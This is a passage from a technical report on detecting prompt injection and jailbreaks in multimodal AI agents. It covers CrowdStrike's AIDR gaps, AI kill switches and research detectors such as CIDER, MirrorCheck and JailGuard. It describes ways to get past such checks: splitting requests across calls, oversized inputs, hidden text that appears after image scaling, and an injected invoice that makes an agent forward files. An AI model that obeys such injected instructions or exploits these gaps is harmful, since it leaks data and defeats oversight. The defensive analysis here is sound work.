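The network and logging collectors are useful mainly for finding out what happened. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes a feature that captures traffic from desktop applications and any browser, but only reports what it finds. CrowdStrike's documentation isn't fully consistent about whether the model's answers are captured. *Falcon Endpoint Collector* lists them as not captured, whereas *Network Inspection* says newer versions of the sensor do capture them. Cloud logs come from Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenTelemetry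 is a common standard for software to report its own activity, and its records contain only what a developer chose to include.

The container sensor runs alongside applications in Kubernetes, a system for running software in isolated units called containers. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications* explains that the sensor captures calls in OpenAI's format without a proxy. The blocking CrowdStrike describes happens later, for example when an attacker tries to break out of the container. CrowdStrike also argues that proxies cannot reliably recognise malicious intent because they don't interpret the text. That is a weak argument against gateways in general, since CrowdStrike's own gateway collectors send the text to AIDR's detectors to check it for malicious intent.

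### One request from capture to verdict

CrowdStrike's *APIs* gives the example of an HR assistant at a fictional company. A user says he is Jason Bourne and asks what information the company has about him. The model calls the `hr-lookup` tool, which returns his old department, an email address, a phone number and three social security numbers. The model then repeats all of this in its answer.

Before showing the user the model's answer, the application sends the conversation to AIDR as JSON, a text format for structured data. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "tool" for a tool's result. The application can add the list of available tools, the user's identity, the model's version and the address the request came from. It also marks the request as input or output, because a policy can have different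 rules for each.

AIDR then applies the policy the security team assigned to this collector. According to CrowdStrike's *Policy Overview*, AIDR checks the policy's inspection rules in order and uses only the first whose conditions match. If none matches, AIDR logs the request without analysing it. A mistake in the conditions can therefore leave requests unanalysed even though they still appear in the log.

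Access rules come next. They depend on facts about the request, such as the user, device or application, and each rule can either let processing continue or stop it. A rule that stops processing also prevents the content checks from running, even if its action is only to report the request or ignore it. If a company exempts a trusted internal assistant this way to reduce false alarms, it also exempts every email and web page the assistant reads, which strangers may have written.

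Prompt rules run the detectors on the content. CrowdStrike's *AIDR Overview* lists eleven detectors. One looks for prompt injection and jailbreaks, another for instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and a third for invisible or misleading characters that can disguise an injection. Others look for personal data, passwords and keys, program code, restricted topics or competitors' names.

Detectors that can alter the content keep its structure, so the application can use the result directly. Detectors that only classify the content, including the one for malicious prompts, first convert the fields to text. CrowdStrike's documentation also describes a message's content as text. Nothing in this description suggests that the prompt detector would examine the picture itself if a developer submitted one as a string of encoded characters. The comparison of products covers whether any of CrowdStrike's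 detectors read images.

In the HR example, the detector for personal data found six items in the answer. AIDR replaced the email address and the social security numbers with labels such as `<US_SSN>`, substituted a different phone number, and reported the name but left it in place. It returned the edited answer with two flags, showing that it had changed the content but had not blocked it. These edits protect the data only if the application shows the user the edited version instead of the original.

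CrowdStrike's example result for a malicious prompt contains a confidence score of 0.977, the code of the analyser that produced it and the position of the message in the conversation. It doesn't identify the words that led to the score, so an analyst has to read the whole message to check whether the alert is a false alarm.

### What goes into the event log

AIDR records an event for each request. Each event contains the content AIDR analysed, the content after any changes, the detectors' results, and details of the user, application, model and policy. It also contains a status. "Allowed" means AIDR found no violation, "reported" means it found one and only recorded it, and "transformed" means it changed the content. "Blocked" means it returned a blocking verdict. "Alerted" means the policy would have blocked the request but was set to report only, which is a common way to try out a new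 rule.

The sample event for the HR answer starts at 02:30:31.220 and ends at 02:30:31.301, so the check took about 81 milliseconds. A second sample, in CrowdStrike's *Next-Gen SIEM*, took about 79. Both are examples rather than benchmarks, with texts of fewer than 200 tokens and no images. CrowdStrike seems to have put the HR example together by hand. The log lists three detected items while the response lists six, and it records that AIDR replaced the name "Mr. Bourne", which still appears in the edited answer.

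When a detector blocks a request, AIDR may skip the remaining detectors to save time, so the log of a blocked request can be less complete than the log of an allowed one. For example, if a message contains both an injection and a stolen password, the log might include only the injection.

### Each call starts without memory

AIDR analyses each call independently and doesn't keep the conversation between calls. This makes no difference for an attack that fits in one message, but AIDR can miss an attack split across several. For example, a user might upload a picture containing half of a forbidden request, wait for the reply, and then type the other half. AIDR checks the halves in separate calls, and each may look harmless.

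Sending the full history with each call doesn't solve this, because AIDR skips earlier messages on the assumption that they have already been checked. If the last message is from the assistant, AIDR analyses only that message. Otherwise it analyses everything since the previous assistant message. It always includes the developer's standing instructions. Without this rule, the early messages in a long conversation would go through the detectors dozens of times.

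A developer might get around the rule by copying earlier turns into an extra field, since AIDR analyses any valid JSON that the application submits. That would bring back the repeated work, and CrowdStrike doesn't suggest it for this purpose. The application can also give related calls the same identifier, which Lapine describes in a release note as a way to correlate events in the logs. This helps an analyst who reads the events together afterwards, but it doesn't give the detectors more context when they analyse each call.

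### Each tool result needs its own check

The same rule can cause AIDR to miss sensitive data in an agent's tool results. In the HR example, the application submitted the complete conversation after the model had written its answer. The last message was from the assistant, so AIDR analysed only that message. The tool's result, which contained all three social security numbers, passed through unchanged and produced no finding. CrowdStrike points this out in its notes to the example.

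If the tool had returned a web page with a hidden instruction to call another tool, the application would have submitted the page to AIDR only after the model had acted on it, and AIDR would have skipped it. For AIDR to catch the instruction, the application has to submit the tool's result while it is still the newest message and wait for the verdict before passing the result to the model.

An agent that uses one tool therefore needs four checks, for the user's request, the model's tool call, the tool's result and the final answer. If the agent makes n tool calls one after another, the number of checks is

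2n + 2

so a task with 20 tool calls needs 42. A developer could save time by checking only the user's request and the final answer. In an indirect injection, though, the user's request is harmless and the final answer may be too, because the damage happens in between. If the developer has to economise, it makes more sense to drop the check on the user's request than the check on a page that a stranger wrote, at least where the users are trusted employees.

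### The limit of one mebibyte

A request to AIDR may contain at most 1 MiB, or 1,048,576 bytes. JSON holds only text, so an application that wants to include an image has to encode it, usually in base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes. The largest image that fits is therefore

1,048,576 × 3/4 = 786,432 bytes = 768 KiB

and a little less in practice, because the conversation and the details about the user take up space as well.

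The 4,000 by 4,000 pixel colour picture in the earlier image-scaling example takes up 48 million bytes uncompressed. Fitting it into 768 KiB means compressing it by a factor of about 61, which will usually damage a photograph visibly. The 1,000 by 1,000 pixel copy has to be compressed by a factor of only about 4, so it is much easier to submit. If that copy is exactly what the model receives, it is also the better one to check.

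A developer who shrinks the picture separately to get it under the limit sends AIDR a version that neither the user nor the model has. If the developer's software and the application use different methods to shrink images, a hidden instruction may appear in the model's copy but not in the one AIDR checks. Strong compression can also alter the tiny changes that make up an adversarial perturbation, so a detector that looks for them may find nothing in the compressed file.

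Sound has the same problem. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample fills 768 KiB in about 25 seconds. An application would have to split a meeting recording across many calls, and since AIDR has no memory between calls, each piece would get a separate verdict.

An application could send a link instead of the file. CrowdStrike's documentation describes a detector that recognises known malicious addresses, but not one that downloads the content at an address. Even if a detector did download it, an attacker who controls the server could return a harmless picture to the detector and a different one to the model.

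### Logging, redacting and blocking

A detector in AIDR can report, transform or block. Reporting creates a record and leaves the traffic unchanged, which suits a rule that produces many false alarms. Transforming edits the content. AIDR can replace a value with a label, or it can use format-preserving encryption to turn a phone number into another that looks equally valid, as when 202-555-0155 became 202-555-0147 in the HR example. The application can later restore the original with data that AIDR returns alongside the answer. AIDR can also "defang" a malicious address by rewriting it so that nobody can open it by accident.

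AIDR marks a request as blocked, but whether the request is actually stopped depends on the collector. CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR for Agents* states that browser and MCP collectors enforce a block automatically, and that gateways do so depending on their configuration. In application code, the developer has to write the code that stops the request. A "blocked" status in such an application's log therefore shows that AIDR returned a block decision, but doesn't prove that the application kept the request from the model.

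Many chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. To block an answer, the collector has to hold back the whole answer, or at least each part of it, until the check is complete. CrowdStrike's collector for Kong, one of the supported gateways, doesn't support streaming, so a company that uses Kong has to choose between streamed answers and this protection.

### What redaction could mean for an image

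In text, the detector can identify the exact characters to remove. CrowdStrike's redaction results identify a field in the JSON and the value found there. For an image, the detector needs to give a location in pixels. If OCR found a hidden instruction in the corner of an invoice, software could paint over that area and pass on the rest, so the model could still read the amount and the date.

Redaction works only where the attack occupies a part of the picture that nobody needs. Painting over an instruction written across a tumour on a CT image also hides the tumour, and the model might then report that the scan looks normal, as the attacker wanted. In the NVIDIA puzzles, the icons are the command, so removing the command removes the picture. An adversarial perturbation may change every pixel slightly, leaving no rectangle to cover. Re-encoding or blurring the whole image might weaken the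 perturbation, but neither is redaction.

It may often be better to withhold the image and tell the user why. The product could also pass on only the extracted text that the task needs, such as the amount on an invoice, though it would need to check that text too. If software edits a picture, it should edit the copy that goes to the model and mark the result as edited, so that a doctor, for example, knows the assistant described an altered scan. It also has to store the original safely, because blacking out part of an image, unlike encrypting a phone number, can't be reversed.

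### If the inspection service fails

An application that waits for AIDR's verdict depends on another service, which can be slow or unavailable. CrowdStrike's API documentation doesn't specify what the application should do then. It can fail open, which means letting requests through unchecked, and users may not notice that the protection is gone. It can also fail closed, which means refusing requests, so the chatbot stops working when the security vendor has an outage.

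For large requests, AIDR may return the HTTP status code 202, which means it has accepted the request but not finished the analysis. The response includes an address where the application can get the result later, which in CrowdStrike's example stays valid for 5,760 minutes (four days). An application that treats every success code as permission to continue would send the content to the model before AIDR has reached a verdict. An application that checks only for a "blocked" flag could do the same, because the example 202 response doesn't contain one.

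An attacker might provoke such a failure deliberately. For example, network inspection doesn't send AIDR any event larger than 1 MiB, so traffic with a large enough body isn't analyzed. An attacker who controls a document can make it as large as the application will accept, and can easily bypass the detectors if the application fails open when a request is too big.

The safer design depends on what the model is about to do. During an outage, an assistant could still answer general questions and log them as unchecked. Before it sends an email, pays an invoice or runs a program, it should wait for the check or ask a person. Oversized images should get the same treatment as failed checks. This is less convenient, but it limits the harm the agent can do during an outage.

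### Cutting off access with an "AI kill switch"

Blocking one request may not be enough if an agent keeps trying. CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can use the switch to stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on a device or group of devices, and cut off its access to the company network. The system records each action.

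The announcement says the product will stop the agent "where it runs", first at the gateway and "soon" on the device itself. CrowdStrike's product page, *AI Detection and Response*, describes cutting off access to designated models and providers at the gateway, and lists enforcement by type of agent as coming soon. The version described there is closer to blocking a model than to stopping a particular agent. Cutting off a model would presumably stop every application that reaches it through the gateway, but not an agent that connects directly or runs a model on its own machine.

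An agent that loses access to its model can't plan further steps, but this doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. A program it started can keep running, and nobody can recall an email it sent. Endpoint software may be able to stop the program, which is a good reason to use it alongside AIDR.

Other vendors offer finer control. In July, JetStream (2026) announced a switch that it says halts one compromised agent within seconds and leaves the others running. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a switch from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. An automatic switch is faster than a manual one, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work, and an attacker who can trigger false alarms can shut down a company's agents.

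Most companies seem reluctant to automate this step. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When an agent exceeds its task, 11% of respondents block it automatically, 38% hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% only record it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

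In debates about dangerous AI, "kill switch" also has a broader meaning, a way to shut down an advanced model altogether. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no such button exists, because powerful systems run across many computers. A company's gateway can stop only that company's use of a model.

### Investigating an alert after the agent has acted

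Suppose an accounts agent reads invoices that arrive by email as pictures. One picture contains faint text telling the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent does so. AIDR raises no alert about the picture, but the detector for personal data flags the outgoing message. The investigator has to work backwards from that alert to the picture.

A security team uses a SIEM to collect and correlate logs. AIDR sends its events to CrowdStrike's SIEM, where the investigator can search for everything the same user and application did around that time. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian can also reconstruct a whole session for supported agents. The reconstruction would show the mailbox tool returning the invoice, the model calling the email tool, and the message leaving the company.

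Attack labels in a SIEM can be misleading. CrowdStrike provides a sample dashboard that matches AIDR's findings to techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The dashboard counts a request as prompt injection if AIDR blocked it and the language detector fired, even if the only problem was that the request was in a language the company doesn't allow. When several detectors fire on one request, the dashboard shows only the last one in its list, so the detectors' original results are better evidence.

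To prove that the picture caused the email, the investigator needs the file as it arrived and the copy that the model received. If nobody kept the model's copy, the investigator might be able to recreate it from the original with the exact software version and resizing settings. CrowdStrike's log format describes message content as text or lists and has no documented place for either image. A company that wants to keep the images will probably have to store them separately and record their hashes with AIDR's identifier for the request. The investigator can also use the original file's hash to search other mailboxes for exact copies.

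The text around the image matters just as much. The user's request shows that the user didn't ask the agent to forward anything. The model's output may repeat the hidden instruction or mention the note it came from, as it did in nearly all the successful attacks in the fruit-sorting study. The tool call shows which files the agent attached and where it tried to send them. The tool's result and the mail server's log show whether the message left. The investigator also needs to know whose account the agent used and what else that account could reach.

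Much of this can be missing because of a setting. When a company sets up a collector, CrowdStrike lets it log either prompts and answers or, for more privacy, only metadata. The metadata still show that a detector fired and how AIDR responded, but not the prompt, the answer or the values the detector found. The investigator in this case would learn that an agent had sent out personal data but couldn't find out why from AIDR.

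The company also needs to find out why AIDR raised no alert about the invoice. The policy may have had no inspection rule that matched, an access rule may have ended processing early, or the application may have submitted the tool's result too late. The event records which parts of the content each detector analysed and how many detectors ran, and AIDR keeps a history of changes to the policy. These records should show whether a detector examined the invoice and missed the instruction or never received it. The company needs a better detector if one missed the instruction, but it has to change how its application calls AIDR if the invoice never reached a detector.

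## How can the image or audio itself be checked for an attack?

A detector can check a picture or recording by extracting the words and checking them as text, by passing the whole input to a guard model, or by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the result changes. Each approach catches only some attacks. All three also depend on the detector receiving the same version of the file as the model, which requires a separate precaution.

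Researchers usually describe a detector's performance with two rates. The true positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and an operator sets the threshold for an alert. A threshold that catches more attacks usually flags more harmless inputs too.

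### Extracting the words and checking them as text

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues warn on Cisco's blog that written instructions in an image may get past text-only safety layers because these layers never receive the words. The application can extract the words with OCR software, which finds the areas that contain letters, recognises the characters and puts the words in reading order. The application then adds the words to the typed prompt and sends the combined text to a text detector, which returns a score or a label. For a recording, speech recognition takes the place of OCR.

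Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much a transcript of the image helps a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They wrote 100 harmful requests into images in six ways, including a numbered list, a flowchart, and a grid that scattered parts of the request among harmless questions. They then had the target model transcribe each image and gave the transcript to the guard. When the typed text showed no sign of the harmful request, guards that read only text blocked none of these attacks without a transcript and 67% to 90% with one.

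The increase in false alarms varied widely between guard models. Transcripts raised the share of attacks that WildGuard blocked by 84 percentage points, and the share of harmless images it blocked by 69. For Llama Guard 3, the increases were 70 and 9 points. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, so ordinary invoices and holiday photographs would presumably cause far fewer false alarms. Still, every guard received the same images, so the difference between them came from the guards themselves. A company that adds OCR should therefore test its text detector again on the extracted text before letting it block anything.

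The detector also works better on the raw transcript than on a paraphrase. WildGuard blocked 92% of the attacks when given the raw transcript, but only 42% when the model had paraphrased it first. The transcript kept about 80% of the original request's content words, while the paraphrase kept 25%. The researchers' full pipeline, which also restated coded requests in plain language, took 1.9 times as long as the guard alone.

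Faint text is harder to detect than these results suggest. The low-contrast images in *Blind, Not Weak* had grey text on white, a difference of 79 brightness levels out of 255. In the doctored medical scans, the faintest text differed from its background by only 17 levels. OCR software may need to increase the contrast to find such text, which can also make it misread noise as letters.

Having the target model do the transcription can keep attackers from gaining an advantage by degrading an image. In one experiment, an image too degraded to transcribe was also too degraded for the target to read. The attacker could choose how to present each request and mostly chose low-contrast images, but it succeeded no more often than an attacker limited to typed text. A separate OCR program lacks this safeguard because it may miss text that the model can read. However, a target model that reads an injected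 instruction may follow it instead of transcribing it.

Transcription doesn't work against a command made of pictures, such as NVIDIA's puzzles, because there are no words to transcribe. If a model also described the pictures, it would return only the names of harmless objects, which a text detector would be unlikely to flag. Small computed perturbations contain no words either, so *Blind, Not Weak* excludes them from its tests.

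For audio, the result of checking a transcript depends on where the harmful request is. In the speech jailbreaks that used computed noise, the user still spoke the request aloud, so a transcript would probably contain it. But a transcript could miss the hidden instruction in the recordings with an artificial echo.

### Guard models that read the image and the text together

A multimodal guard model receives the picture and the typed text as one input, so it can judge their combined meaning. Microsoft's catalogue page for an older guard, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, gives the example of a user asking "how do I buy this" about an image. The request is harmless if the picture shows a bicycle, but perhaps not if it shows an illegal drug. Neither OCR nor a text detector could distinguish these two cases.

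This joint reading also helps when a harmful request is split between text and an image, because one detector receives both parts. *Blind, Not Weak* tested such attacks by putting roughly the first 30% of each request in the typed prompt and the rest in an image. Without a guard, 34% of the attacks succeeded. WildGuard, which reads only text, reduced this to 28%, a difference small enough to be chance. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, reduced it to 2%. WildGuard did almost as well, at 5%, when given a pipeline's transcript of the image along with the typed text.

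Llama Guard 4, Meta's multimodal guard, has 12 billion parameters and can run on a single GPU, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It shares its image encoder with two of the Llama 4 models and evaluates the prompt's text and image together. It outputs a label, safe or unsafe, so a developer who wants a different threshold has to use the probability the model assigns to the label.

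In Meta's in-house test, reported in the model card, Llama Guard 4 recognised 69% of unsafe responses in English text-only conversations, with a false positive rate of 11%. It recognised 41% in conversations with one image and 61% in those with several, with a false positive rate of 9% in both cases. These figures are for checking the model's answers, and checking prompts may be harder. Microsoft's page on Llama Guard 3 Vision reports lower recall and more false positives for prompts than for answers, because it is often unclear what someone means by a question about a picture.

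Newer guards do better on their developers' own tests. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) presents a guard with 3 billion parameters that examines a model's written reasoning as well as the question and answer. On a benchmark built for the project, its average F1 score was 93%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard 4 and 89% for GPT-5. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are real.) However, Llama Guard 4 was at a disadvantage if it had never been trained on reasoning traces. A guard that needs the answer can't stop a request before the model runs, but it can still keep the answer from the user.

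### Harmful content is different from an injected instruction

All the multimodal guards described so far look for harmful content. Llama Guard 4's test covers 13 categories. ShieldGemma 2, a smaller guard, classifies images under policies such as sexual and dangerous content, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports a test with about 500 examples per policy. The guards in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) have similar purposes, and one looks for toxic meanings that arise only when text and image are combined. The paper also shows that an attacker can alter safe inputs so that guards wrongly flag them, which could block legitimate images.

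The hidden instruction that made the accounts agent forward old invoices contains no violence, hate or sexual material. A guard trained to detect such material would be correct, by the standards of its training, to label the instruction safe, but the agent may still send the files. The same guard would also label safe the instruction in the doctored scans to call an organ healthy.

Detecting an injection differs from detecting a harmful request because the detector must judge whether content that the model should only read contains instructions aimed at the model. A text detector trained on injections can make this judgement about words extracted from an image or audio. *Blind, Not Weak* tested harmful requests, not injections, so its results show that transcription recovers the words but not how well an injection detector would judge them.

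*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a framework that checks text and images separately and masks the parts it flags as untrusted before the model processes them. In the paper's own test, the framework detected 94% of multimodal injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering and 66% for safety fine-tuning. This is weak evidence because keyword filters are easy to beat, and fine-tuning makes a model more resistant to attacks rather than turning it into a detector.

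*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also addresses instructions injected through images, video and audio. A lightweight detection step switches on a defence when needed, but the defence alters the model's internal activity, which requires access that a company using someone else's hosted model doesn't have.

### Comparing an input with an altered copy

An attacker tunes a computed perturbation to one exact file. A detector can therefore alter the file in a way that hardly affects an ordinary picture but may break the attack and change the model's response. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) applied this idea to image classifiers.

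One way to squeeze an image is to use fewer brightness levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, all values from 96 to 127 become the same, so a pixel that the attacker changed from 120 to 115 gets the same value it would have had without the attack. Another way is to replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to isolated pixels. The detector runs the classifier on the original and squeezed images, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

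In early tests, feature squeezing reached 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that it detected 98.8% of handwritten digits and 87.5% of small colour photographs altered by a stronger attack. But *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker who knows about the squeezing can make an image that gets the same classification with and without it. Later methods still made this comparison but looked for changes that are harder to fake.

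### CIDER: removing noise and comparing the image with the text

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced CIDER in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*. It targets jailbreaks that combine a harmful typed request with a perturbed image. They found that the perturbation makes the image's encoding more similar to the request's. Removing noise from the image reduces this similarity.

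CIDER first converts the text and the image to lists of numbers. It measures how similar they are with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It then runs a denoiser on the image for 350 steps and measures the similarity again every 50 steps. The score is the largest drop:

D = cos(T, I₀) − min cos(T, Iₖ), for k = 50, 100, …, 350

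T is the list for the text, I₀ is the list for the original image, and Iₖ is the list after k steps of denoising. CIDER flags the image if D is greater than a threshold, τ (tau). The following numbers are invented, with τ set at 0.05.

| Image | Similarity before | Lowest similarity after | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photograph | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | Flag |
| Ordinary photograph | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Pass |
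| Photograph with large printed words | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 | Pass |

The last row shows why the method should miss written text. Denoising removes fine computed noise, but large letters survive it.

To set the real threshold, Xu and colleagues paired each of 40 harmful requests with each of five clean images, and chose τ so that 95% of the 200 pairs passed. This fixed the false positive rate on those pairs at 5%. CIDER then detected about 80% of 800 pairs of harmful requests and perturbed images. With CIDER in place, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. The check added about one second per request.

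False alarms seem to be much more common on ordinary questions. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, CIDER reduced the models' performance by about 30%. Refusing 5% of the questions at random would reduce it by only about 5%, so CIDER must have refused far more than that. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to CIDER's policy of refusing to answer whenever it flags an image. The threshold probably contributed too, because they set it using harmful requests, whereas MM-Vet's questions are harmless.

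CIDER's dependence on the typed text also limits it against injections. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to process an invoice, and the invoice image contains a perturbation that makes the agent forward files. The typed request is innocent, and the perturbation can work without making the image more similar to that request, so denoising may not lower the similarity.

### MirrorCheck: drawing the picture again from its caption

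*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks an image without needing a harmful request for comparison. It has the target model caption the image, then gives the caption to an image generator. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus. Image encoders convert both pictures to vectors, and MirrorCheck flags the original if the vectors' cosine similarity falls below a threshold.

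In one test with a single encoder, clean images had an average similarity of 0.72 and attacked images 0.50. The researchers set the threshold where the difference between the true and false positive rates was greatest. Choosing a threshold this way requires examples of attacked images as well as clean ones, so a threshold that works for known attacks may not work for new ones.

Each MirrorCheck experiment used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and measured the share that the detector classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. A version of MirrorCheck that picks its generator and encoders at random scored between 67% and 99%, depending on the target model and the attack. In the same comparison, feature squeezing scored 51% to 65%, and CIDER 77% to 87%. MirrorCheck's worst result was on MiniGPT-4, where it scored 67%, well below CIDER's 85%. The similarity scores for clean and attacked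 images were also closer together on that model, at 0.65 and 0.57.

The random choices are meant to stop an attacker from tailoring an image to the detector. Accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders against an attacker who knew the whole design, but that experiment used only ten image-target pairs.

MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image, 5 to generate a picture and 10 to compare it with the input image. Fares and colleagues say that using fewer generation steps can cut the total to 1.2 seconds. That is hard to reconcile with a 10-second comparison unless they sped up the comparison too.

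The method can detect an attack only if the attack changes the caption. A model may correctly describe the pictures in one of NVIDIA's puzzles and still act on the command when the user gives it a task. The method may also miss small but serious errors. If the model describes a diseased organ as healthy, the generator may produce a scan so similar to the original that the encoders detect little difference.

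### JailGuard: asking the same question about several copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes several altered copies of an input, for example by rotating or blurring an image, and gives each one to the target model. It flags the input if the model's answers differ by more than a set threshold. Copies of an ordinary picture should produce similar answers, while a fragile attack may work on some copies and fail on others.

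The 2025 journal version tested JailGuard on 11,000 items in all, with 15 types of attack through text and images. These included hijacking as well as jailbreaks, with two kinds of injection through images. JailGuard classified 83% of image inputs correctly, and it wrongly flagged just under 20% of harmless inputs. Four copies worked almost as well as eight, which halves the number of answers the model has to generate. When Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard, it took eight to nine times as long as the model alone.

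Xu and colleagues also found that JailGuard's detection rate depended on the target model, from 32% on InstructBLIP to 94% on GPT-4V. This is probably because a model with good safety training will refuse some copies of a harmful request and answer others. If the model complies every time, the answers agree and JailGuard doesn't detect the attack. It would probably also miss a robust attack, such as a large printed sign that still works from a distance and in poor light.

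An application has to disable an agent's tools while testing the copies. Otherwise the agent could send the attacker's email several times.

### Later tests on the same attacks

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compared several of these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

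| Attack | No defence | CIDER | MirrorCheck | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, with the request printed in the image | 84.0% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 4.1% |
| Small perturbation of the image | 51.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Forbidden words coded by colour and explained by text | 94.8% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 20.2% |

All three detectors look useful here, but judging them also requires their false positive rates, because a detector that blocked almost everything would also let few attacks through. Their ranking also depends on which requests are tested. On another set of requests, VLSU, 23% of FigStep attacks got past Llama Guard 4 and 18% got past CIDER.

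A guard trained on harmful content stops perturbations, probably because the perturbation only weakens the target model's refusal and the harmful request remains in the typed text, where the guard can detect it. The guard would lose this advantage in an injection where the user's request is innocent.

CIDER's result on FigStep is more puzzling, since denoising should leave printed words intact. *Blind, Not Weak* got the opposite result on six kinds of written image, including FigStep. CIDER caught 1% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images. But the paper's researchers later found errors in their version of CIDER and hadn't repeated this test after correcting them. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on CIDER for written text, which its designers never claimed it could detect.

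### Checking the copy that the model receives

Any of these detectors can fail if it examines the wrong version of a file. In an image-scaling attack, for instance, it has to examine the shrunken copy. The application should therefore finish every conversion, run the detectors on the result, and send that same result to the model. It can compare hashes of the inspected and submitted copies, and if they differ, the check doesn't count.

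This adds little work, because the application has to shrink the picture anyway. But the model's provider may shrink it again. A developer can avoid this by keeping pictures within the provider's size limit, if the provider publishes one. Otherwise, test patterns may reveal how a system resizes images. Trail of Bits offered to teach this technique in its Black Hat talk as a way to find vulnerable systems, and a defender could use it to reproduce the provider's resizing.

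A security team can also use Anamorpher, the company's free tool for making such images, to create a few examples and test whether its detectors catch them in the deployed application. The tool adjusts brightness and colour, especially in dark areas, so that hidden text emerges after scaling, according to CyberInsider's *invisible image hack tricks ai tools into leaking sensitive user data*.

The original is also worth checking. Shrinking a picture normally makes small text harder to read, so words that OCR finds only in the smaller copy are suspicious, whatever their content. This comparison would need testing on ordinary images, since OCR sometimes mistakes textures for letters.

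Conversions other than resizing also matter. White letters on a transparent background are invisible on a white web page, but they become legible if software fills the background with black. Some applications cut a large picture into tiles, and a detector that receives only a shrunken copy of the whole picture may miss small text in one of them. The Black Hat abstract also lists dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

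Changing the sampling rate creates an equivalent risk for sound. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so software should filter out anything higher before converting to that rate. If it doesn't, a tone at 17,000 hertz, which many adults can't hear, becomes an audible tone at 1,000 hertz in the converted recording. A detector that received the original recording would then analyse a different sound from the one the model received.

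Checking the exact copy helps detect perturbations because it preserves the pattern the detector needs. This check doesn't identify an attack by itself, and resizing doesn't make symbolic pictures any easier to interpret.

### Which methods cover which attacks

In the table, "demonstrated" means at least one of the tests above found the method effective against that kind of attack, though not necessarily reliable. "Plausible" means the method should work in principle, but those tests didn't measure it. "Not covered" means the attack contains nothing the method is suited to detect. The guard column covers guards trained on harmful content in text and images, and the last column shows whether checking the model's copy helps expose the attack.

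| Attack | Extracted text | Multimodal guard | Altered copies | Model's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request written in an image | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, with conflicting results for CIDER | Plausible |
| Injected instruction written in an image | Plausible, with an injection detector | Not covered unless the instruction is itself harmful | Demonstrated for image injections by JailGuard | Plausible |
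| Text that appears after resizing | Plausible on the resized copy | Plausible on the resized copy, if the text is harmful | Plausible | Plausible |
| Perturbed image with a harmful typed request | Plausible, from the typed request | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Plausible, by preserving the pattern |
| Perturbed image with a harmless typed request | Not covered | Not covered | Demonstrated by MirrorCheck when the caption changes | Plausible, by preserving the pattern |
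| Command made of pictures | Not covered | Not covered unless the command is itself harmful | Plausible, if the copies produce different answers | Not covered |
| Harmful request split between text and image | Demonstrated when one detector receives both parts | Demonstrated | Demonstrated for the colour code | Not covered |
| Harmful request spoken aloud | Plausible | Not covered | Plausible | Plausible |
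| Altered sound with no audible instruction | Not covered | Not covered | Plausible | Plausible, if conversion makes it audible |

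## How can an attack be detected from the model's internal state or behaviour?

A successful attack changes what the model does, whether it arrives as faint text, a row of icons or an echo in a recording. A defender who can't recognise the malicious file may still find evidence in the numbers the model computes while reading the file, the series of inputs the attacker sent while preparing it, or what an agent does after reading it.

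### How a linear probe reads the model's activations

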